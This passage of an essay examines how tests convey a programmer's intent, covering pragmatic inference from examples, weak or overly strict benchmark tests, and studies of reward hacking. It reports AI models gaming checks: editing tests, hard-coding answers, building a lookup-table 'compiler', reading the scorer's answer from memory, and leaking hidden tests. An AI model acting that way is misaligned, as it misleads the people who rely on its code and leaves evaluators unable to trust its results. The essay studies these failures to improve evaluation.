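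However, their score favours some repetition, which an efficient teacher avoids, so it could be unfair to a short, carefully chosen suite. In the sorting suite, each test rules out a mistake that the other three allow, so leaving one out may lead the synthesizer to a wrong program.

### Tests that let wrong programs pass

Studies of coding benchmarks show how often a program can pass its tests without doing what the author wanted. HumanEval originally averaged 9.6 tests per task, and EvalPlus raised this to 764.1. With the extra tests, GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Nearly all of the 26 models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse, and two open-source models that had been no better than ChatGPT overtook it.

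One of the wrong programs was ChatGPT's function for finding common elements. It sorted the elements and then converted the sorted list to a set, a Python data type that does not keep elements in order. The original tests still passed because they used small numbers that happened to come out in order. A test in which both lists were [6, 8, 1] exposed the mistake.

Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues reduced the suites in several ways and checked how many of GPT-4's wrong programs still passed.

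| Tests kept for each task | Average number of tests | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to run the same branches of the code | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to catch the same artificial faults | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Enough for all three purposes | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| All tests | 764.1 | 76.2% |

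The artificial faults are small changes to the reference solution, such as "<" in place of "≤". Choosing tests to catch mistakes that other models had made worked much better, with only two or three more tests per task. As in the experiments on human teachers, choosing good examples depended on considering the right alternatives.

These figures are from 2023, but more recent benchmarks have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. They had a language model write subtly wrong repairs that passed the existing tests, then write new tests that those repairs would fail. This is Bergadano and Gunetti's strategy, with a language model supplying the alternatives. The new tests rejected about one in five of the patches from 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The top system's score dropped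 from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

*UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to add tests, found 36 SWE-bench tasks with insufficient tests. Of the patches that had passed those tasks, 15.7% were wrong in SWE-bench Verified and 28.4% were wrong in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. These percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they can't be compared with Yu and colleagues' one in five.

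Regression tests are especially likely to miss effects elsewhere in the code. In a case from *Probe to Generate* (2026), developers changed Django's function for making text safe to display on a web page. Another function, which finds web addresses in text, needed a matching change. The developers' test checked only the output of the first function, so a patch that didn't change the second could still pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looked at the opposite problem, patches that change too much. Faulty extra changes accounted for 36.4% of the patches it judged certainly incorrect.

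A patch that fails a stronger test is not always obviously wrong. In the password task, the developers' repair converts the password to a string, and 25 patches that omit this step passed the original test. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because they fail if the password is a number. But in their summary, the only change requested in the issue is a different way of passing the password, and numeric passwords aren't mentioned. The conversion is evidence that the developers wanted to allow numeric passwords, but a model given only the issue has to infer this.

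### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also fail programs that meet every requirement in the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from the Verified set, each reviewed by at least six engineers. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the developers' solution that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description, and another 5.1% had other problems.

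OpenAI picked the 138 tasks from those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so impossible tasks are bound to be common among them. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, which would be about 16% of the whole set if none of the other 362 had these flaws. Nobody audited those 362, so the true rate could be higher.

In one task, a user of the code checker Pylint wanted its diagrams to show the types given in the code. The developers' solution included a new function called get_annotation, and their tests import it by name. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails, although nothing in the issue tells it to write one. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers fixed three problems at once and tested all three, but the task description covers only one.

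A model may pass a test without inferring what its author wanted. OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests depend on a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history.

After that audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then found similar problems there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of all tasks), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. A separate audit, described in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found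 that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names.

OpenAI's audit probably found a larger share of the overly strict tests than of the overly loose ones. Its filter was based on how models had failed, and a test that is too loose lets wrong code pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Yu and colleagues, who searched specifically for wrong patches that pass, strengthened the tests for about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and for a similar share of a sample from SWE-bench Pro. These figures do not contradict each other, because a task can have room for stronger tests without being broken.

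OpenAI attributes the overly strict tests to their original purpose, which was to check one particular change. That purpose also limits what a synthesizer could infer from the tests if it did see them. In the pragmatic model, the speaker who wants the program also chooses the examples, but in SWE-bench one person may report a problem and another may fix it and write the tests. The name get_annotation is good evidence about the developer's solution but almost no evidence about what the Pylint user wanted. A test that checks whether the types appear in the diagram would be evidence about both.

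## Do the tests count against a program that memorises them?

Since a lookup-table program passes every test it stores, any evidence against it has to come from what the tests reveal about their author. The argument goes like this:

1. The author knew what the program should do.
2. The author chose the tests to convey that behaviour or to check for it.
3. An author who wanted a lookup table would have chosen different tests.
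4. So the author probably wanted a general rule, and a program that only stores the answers is wrong even though it passes.

The argument holds even with a weaker version of the first premise. A spreadsheet user who has never thought about "Ludwig van Beethoven" doesn't know exactly what the program should do, but certainly wants it to handle names other than Richard Feynman's.

The second premise covers two purposes, and both concern more than the tested inputs. Someone who conveys a rule by example expects the reader to apply it to other inputs. Someone who checks a sorting function on [3, 2, 1] treats that list as a sample of how the function behaves on others. In both cases the author had to know the answers to write the tests, so a program that only returns those answers is usually no use to them.

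The third premise is the one that depends on the pragmatic model, and it is much shakier.

### Doubling or a table

An illustrative calculation, not a published result, shows how the third premise can fail. A function takes a whole number from 1 to 4. Its author supplies two tests, first 1 → 2 and then 3 → 6. The listener considers three programs and starts with no preference among them.

| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
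|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the input | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Table for 1 and 3, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the author chooses examples as the RSA speaker does in the four-cell game, one at a time, with α = 1 and no repeats.

An author who wants doubling has four possible first tests. Two of them, 2 → 4 and 4 → 8, fit no other program on the list, so each scores 1. The other two, including 1 → 2, also fit the table, so each scores 1/2. The scores total 3, so the author picks 1 → 2 with probability (1/2)/3 = 1/6.

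An author who wants the table has no single test that only the table fits, because 1 → 2 and 3 → 6 also fit doubling, and 2 → 0 and 4 → 0 also fit "always 0". All four tests score 1/2, so the author picks 1 → 2 with probability 1/4.

After that test, only doubling and the table remain. The next test, 3 → 6, leaves both possible, whereas a test of 2 or 4 would rule one out. The probability of choosing 3 → 6 is therefore 1/5 whichever program the author wants. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 1/30 for doubling and 1/20 for the table, so the pragmatic listener assigns 60% to the table and 40% to doubling.

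The third premise predicts the opposite. With this list of programs, an author who wanted doubling could have ruled out the table immediately by giving the example 2 → 4, and the listener counts the absence of that example as evidence against doubling.

A different list of alternatives reverses the result. Suppose it contains the six tables that store the doubled value for two of the four inputs and return 0 for the others. Each true test of doubling now also fits three of the tables, so an author who wants doubling has no reason to prefer one test and picks 1 → 2 with probability 1/4. An author who wants the table for 1 and 3 has a slight reason to show a zero, because 2 → 0 fits three programs and 1 → 2 fits four. That author picks 1 → 2 with probability 3/14. The second test has probability 1/3 in both cases, so the two tests favour doubling by only 7 to 6.

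The next table adds two variations: a stricter author, with α = 4, and a listener who thinks from the start that doubling is 99 times as probable as the lookup table for 1 and 3.

| Alternatives to doubling | Equal priors, α = 1 | Equal priors, α = 4 | Prior of 99 to 1 for doubling, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table and "always 0" | 1.5 to 1 for the table | 8.5 to 1 for the table | 66 to 1 for doubling |
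| All six two-entry tables | 1.2 to 1 for doubling | 2.1 to 1 for doubling | 116 to 1 for doubling |

A stricter author makes both results more extreme, so the premise still fails if we assume that authors choose carefully. The results in the last column depend almost entirely on the prior. At α = 1, the choice of tests changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.5, and in one of the two cases it changes them in the wrong direction.

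In the first case, it is a mistake to assume that the author considered the table. Most people who write 1 → 2 and 3 → 6 have never thought of a program that doubles 1 and 3 and returns 0 for every other input, just as the teachers in Aboody and colleagues' study did not think of rules about spelling. An author who never thought of the table had no reason to prefer 2 → 4 to 3 → 6, so the choice between them is not evidence for or against the table.

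### When the author does want a table

It is reasonable to assume a priori that people rarely ask for tables, but some programs are tables. A function that returns a country's telephone code has to store 33 for France, 81 for Japan and 55 for Brazil, because the names don't determine the numbers. If the tests list every country, storing all the answers is the right solution.

The outputs usually show which kind of program the author wants, whatever the reasons for choosing the inputs. Suppose that half of all authors want one of 100 equally likely simple rules, and the other half want a table whose two entries could each be any number from 1 to 100. Doubling then has a prior of 1/200. The table containing 2 and 6 has a prior of 1/20,000, because it is one of 10,000 possible tables. Tables as a group started out as probable as rules, but the two tests favour doubling over the table by 100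 to 1. With three-entry tables and a third test that also fits doubling, the ratio would be 10,000 to 1.

This is strong evidence against memorisation even if the author wasn't cooperative, but only when the outputs follow a simple rule. No simple rule fits the telephone codes, so the same reasoning leads to a lookup table.

Tax bands are a mixed case because the program has to store the thresholds and rates, which nobody could work out from a principle, but can apply one formula to every income between two thresholds. A correct program would therefore store the bands, not just the incomes in the tests. Testing a pair of incomes on either side of a threshold shows the reader which number to store.

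Doubling is also the safer choice, for the same reason that ordinary sorting was when the tests included no negative numbers. If the person who chose 1 → 2 and 3 → 6 doesn't care about 2 and 4, doubling is as good as the table. The table is better only if that person wants 0 for the other inputs.

### Do language models use this evidence?

Language models now write much of the code that has to pass such tests, so it matters whether they can infer a general program from examples. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) tested models on tasks with lists, strings and simple graphics. Models with only general training did poorly. Further training on similar tasks improved them greatly, as long as the new problems resembled those in the training.

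Later systems do better. In Chan and Cotterell's comparison, the method that combined a language model's prior with well-chosen questions needed up to 10.5 fewer examples than the model alone. *DatalogBench* (2026) tested six models on writing programs in Datalog, a logic-based query language, from a description in words. Adding one input-output example raised average accuracy by 5.7 or 6.9 percentage points, depending on how the prompt described the data. Claude Opus 5 with one example had the highest accuracy, 75.7%.

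Examples clearly help, but these results don't show that models consider why someone chose them. In Chan and Cotterell's system, an algorithm picks the inputs, and in *DatalogBench* an example could help just by ruling out programs that fail it.

CodeRSA, the system described in *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation*, reasons about a user's choice of instruction, not of examples. A language model first writes ten candidate programs for the user's instruction, then writes an instruction that would describe each one. CodeRSA compares the candidates in pairs, and a candidate wins if the user's instruction supports it more distinctively than the instruction written for its rival does. The final score combines the share of comparisons a candidate wins with the average probability the model assigns it under all the instructions.

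CodeRSA selected correct programs more often than the other methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B on the strengthened version of HumanEval, it reached 59.9%, compared with 49.9% for ranking candidates by their probability given the instruction. Without the averaging term, the pairwise comparisons beat this probability ranking in only six of the 12 combinations.

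A plain RSA calculation over the same candidates and instructions also did worse than CodeRSA in the settings where the researchers tried it. They attribute this to paraphrases. If five of the alternative instructions mean the same thing, the modelled speaker has to spread probability over all five, which changes the result even though the paraphrases add no new meaning. The doubling example had a similar problem, since its answer depended on which alternatives were listed.

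Other researchers have studied whether models choose informative messages themselves. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, compared a small model, Llama-3-8B, with the RSA speaker in a game about describing one of seven pieces of furniture. The model's scores correlated positively with the RSA speaker's, but not closely enough to conclude that the model was a pragmatic speaker.

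Newer models look better as teachers. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models a network of connected points, each with a reward, and the route a learner had taken through it. The learner knew only some of the connections, and the model could reveal one more. The formula that best predicted most models' choices described an ideal teacher, who works out from the route what the learner doesn't know. People were more divided, and some just revealed connections between points with high rewards.

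However, the models did not respond to help as people did. People taught better after they had to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know. The models also marked sensible connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

There is little evidence about how models respond to examples that a person chose for them. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated deliberate teaching differently from an answer that a teacher had revealed by accident. This evidence is weak because the study had only 30 trials per condition and the models are now old.

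A direct test would adapt Shafto and colleagues' experiment with the lines. Researchers could give a model the same examples twice, describing them once as chosen by a user and once as drawn at random, and check whether it writes a different program. None of these studies ran such a test.

### Knowing the intention and passing another way

When a model submits a program that memorises the tests, it may have inferred the author's intent incorrectly, or it may have inferred it correctly and stored the answers anyway. Better inference from examples could prevent only the first kind of failure.

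One way to tell whether a model misunderstood the user's intention or ignored it is to ask the model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer to compare with o3's. o3's code searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it instead of calculating its own. When METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

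This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method. The code looks the answer up while running, so it isn't quite memorisation, but it has the same defect of working only where an answer already exists.

An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that o3 had inferred the user's intention when it wrote the code. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its reward hacking was what the user wanted, so in those cases it may have misunderstood. METR also told o3 in advance to solve a task in the intended way, or not to cheat. It tested each wording 20 times, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. If the problem had been a failure to infer the intention, stating it should have helped much more.

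Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, separated the two without relying on a model's account of itself. They altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct program fails such a test, so a model whose program passes must have broken the instructions.

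ImpossibleBench makes two versions of each task. One changes a single expected output. The other keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it, so no ordinary function can pass both. On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the first kind and 54% of the second. On short contest problems with one changed output, it passed only 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote a special case, such as a line that returns "not prime" if the input is 7. Such a line is a lookup table with one entry. On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed output, OpenAI's models used special cases in most of their passes, while the Claude models mostly edited the tests.

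The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. The prompts made no significant difference to performance on the original problems. GPT-5 had the same specification each time, so its understanding of the function can't explain the change.

The loose prompts also left the model to infer whether the user would trust the specification or the tests if they disagreed. Programmers sometimes update a test and forget the description, so a model that follows the test may be making a reasonable guess. The strict prompt removes that ambiguity, which makes its results better evidence about incentive. With similarly strict wording, GPT-5 still passed 54% of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks.

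### Memorisation on problems that have a solution

Impossible tasks show what a model does when it cannot pass honestly, but *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) mostly used problems that a general program can solve. The study put 154 hard contest problems in a folder where the model could read the tests, edit them or copy their answers, and held back up to 30% of the tests for each problem. It ran three commercial coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run code by itself.

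Nine of the problems were ambiguous, usually because several outputs were correct but the tests accepted only one, sometimes for no reason a contestant could discover. The table counts hard-coded and heuristic solutions. Hard-coded solutions store or read the answers to particular tests. Heuristic solutions have some general method but cut corners, for instance by solving small inputs properly and returning 0 for all large ones.

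| Agent and model | Hard-coded, 145 clear problems | Heuristic, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded, 9 ambiguous problems | Heuristic, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These agents hardly ever memorised tests on clear problems, even though they could see the answers. Memorisation was common only where a correct general program could fail the tests. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the pattern fits an explanation based on incentives. In many of these cases, the models could describe or solve the general problem, and they memorised the answers when solving it was not enough to pass.

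Gabor and colleagues also compare their results with *ImpossibleBench*. GPT-5 hard-coded answers in four of their nine ambiguous problems but cheated in around 0% of *ImpossibleBench*'s comparable contest problems, which have false tests. They suggest that models are more likely to hard-code a correct but arbitrary answer than a wrong one. If so, the models distinguish between what the author would accept and reject, and this affects how they cheat.

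Storing answers is not always cheating. In one submission, Claude's program calculated the correct number, then checked it against a list of known results to decide how many decimal places to print. The number of decimal places required by the tests differed for each answer and followed no rule. The human reviewers accepted the program because it stored only what nobody could have worked out, like the telephone codes.

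The held-back tests were an imperfect check. In three cases, a heuristic solution by Claude passed all of them because the original suite had few tests that could have exposed the shortcut. Some honest solutions failed a held-back test because they were slow or missed an unusual input. Language models that read the problem and the submitted code were more accurate. On the clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly accused one honest solution and, as far as the researchers know, missed no cheating. So a model can recognise a memorising program when asked to find one, which is further evidence that failing to see the difference is not the main cause of cheating.

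A revision in May 2026 added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Cheating showed no significant trend over time across all the models. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they improved, but because the set of problems was fixed, this may only mean that they could solve more of them without cheating and now cheat on harder tasks instead.

### A compiler made of stored answers

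Larger programs give models more reason to take shortcuts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a full specification and tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query.

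One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. In one run, an agent used GCC, a compiler already on the machine, to find the correct output for every visible test program and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

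No one could infer from any set of tests that the author wanted a compiler for only a few dozen particular programs, and here the specification described the whole language. An earlier attempt in the same run produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure managing the run kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

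Cases like this were rare. Most of the gap between visible and hidden scores came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows didn't recognise columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but say this kind of failure isn't deliberate. It could equally come from the difficulty of building a large system, so the gap is a poor measure of how often a model knowingly ignores what the author wants.

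Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, though nearly all models did equally well on the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to stronger models being better at inferring the intended design from the specification and the tests, but stronger models are also better at building the design once they have inferred it.

### What better inference can fix

Inferring which program the author probably wants has a limited effect when the score depends only on passing the visible tests. In the compiler example, the agent may be certain that the author wants a real compiler, but the table still scores 97% and the real compiler 53%.

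Training can give a model the same preference. Models learn to code partly through reinforcement learning, which makes whatever earned a high score more likely to recur. A memorising program and a general one earn the same reward if both pass the tests, but if the general one is hard to write, attempts at memorising earn more on average. METR suspects that o3 learned to cheat this way, because the tasks it cheated on resemble those that developers train models to score highly on.

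Hidden tests give a model an incentive to infer how the program should behave on inputs it hasn't seen, but they need enough weight. If the search procedure in the compiler run had weighted visible and hidden tests equally, the lookup table would still have scored higher, 48.5% to 48%.

Adding visible tests has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. Extra tests help a model that could have built the right program but had no reason to, and they can't give a model that ability if it lacks it.

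The tests also have to stay hidden. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how it scores the runs with cheating:

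| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating, so the lowest figure may understate what the model can do.

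A judge separate from the programmer can still infer what the author meant the tests to check, and reject a table that passes them all. This gets harder as programs grow. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in their impossible tasks, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. METR warns against punishing a model whenever a judge catches it cheating, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the judge misses. METR suggests fixing the weakness in the scoring program instead.

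Memorisation could become harder to detect if models get better at predicting which tests people write. A model that has learned that testers favour empty lists and boundary values could predict which inputs the hidden tests contain, and handle those correctly without solving the general problem.

Inferring the intended program is most useful when a model can act on the inference without failing the task. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, models could end a task by reporting that the tests and the specification disagreed. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
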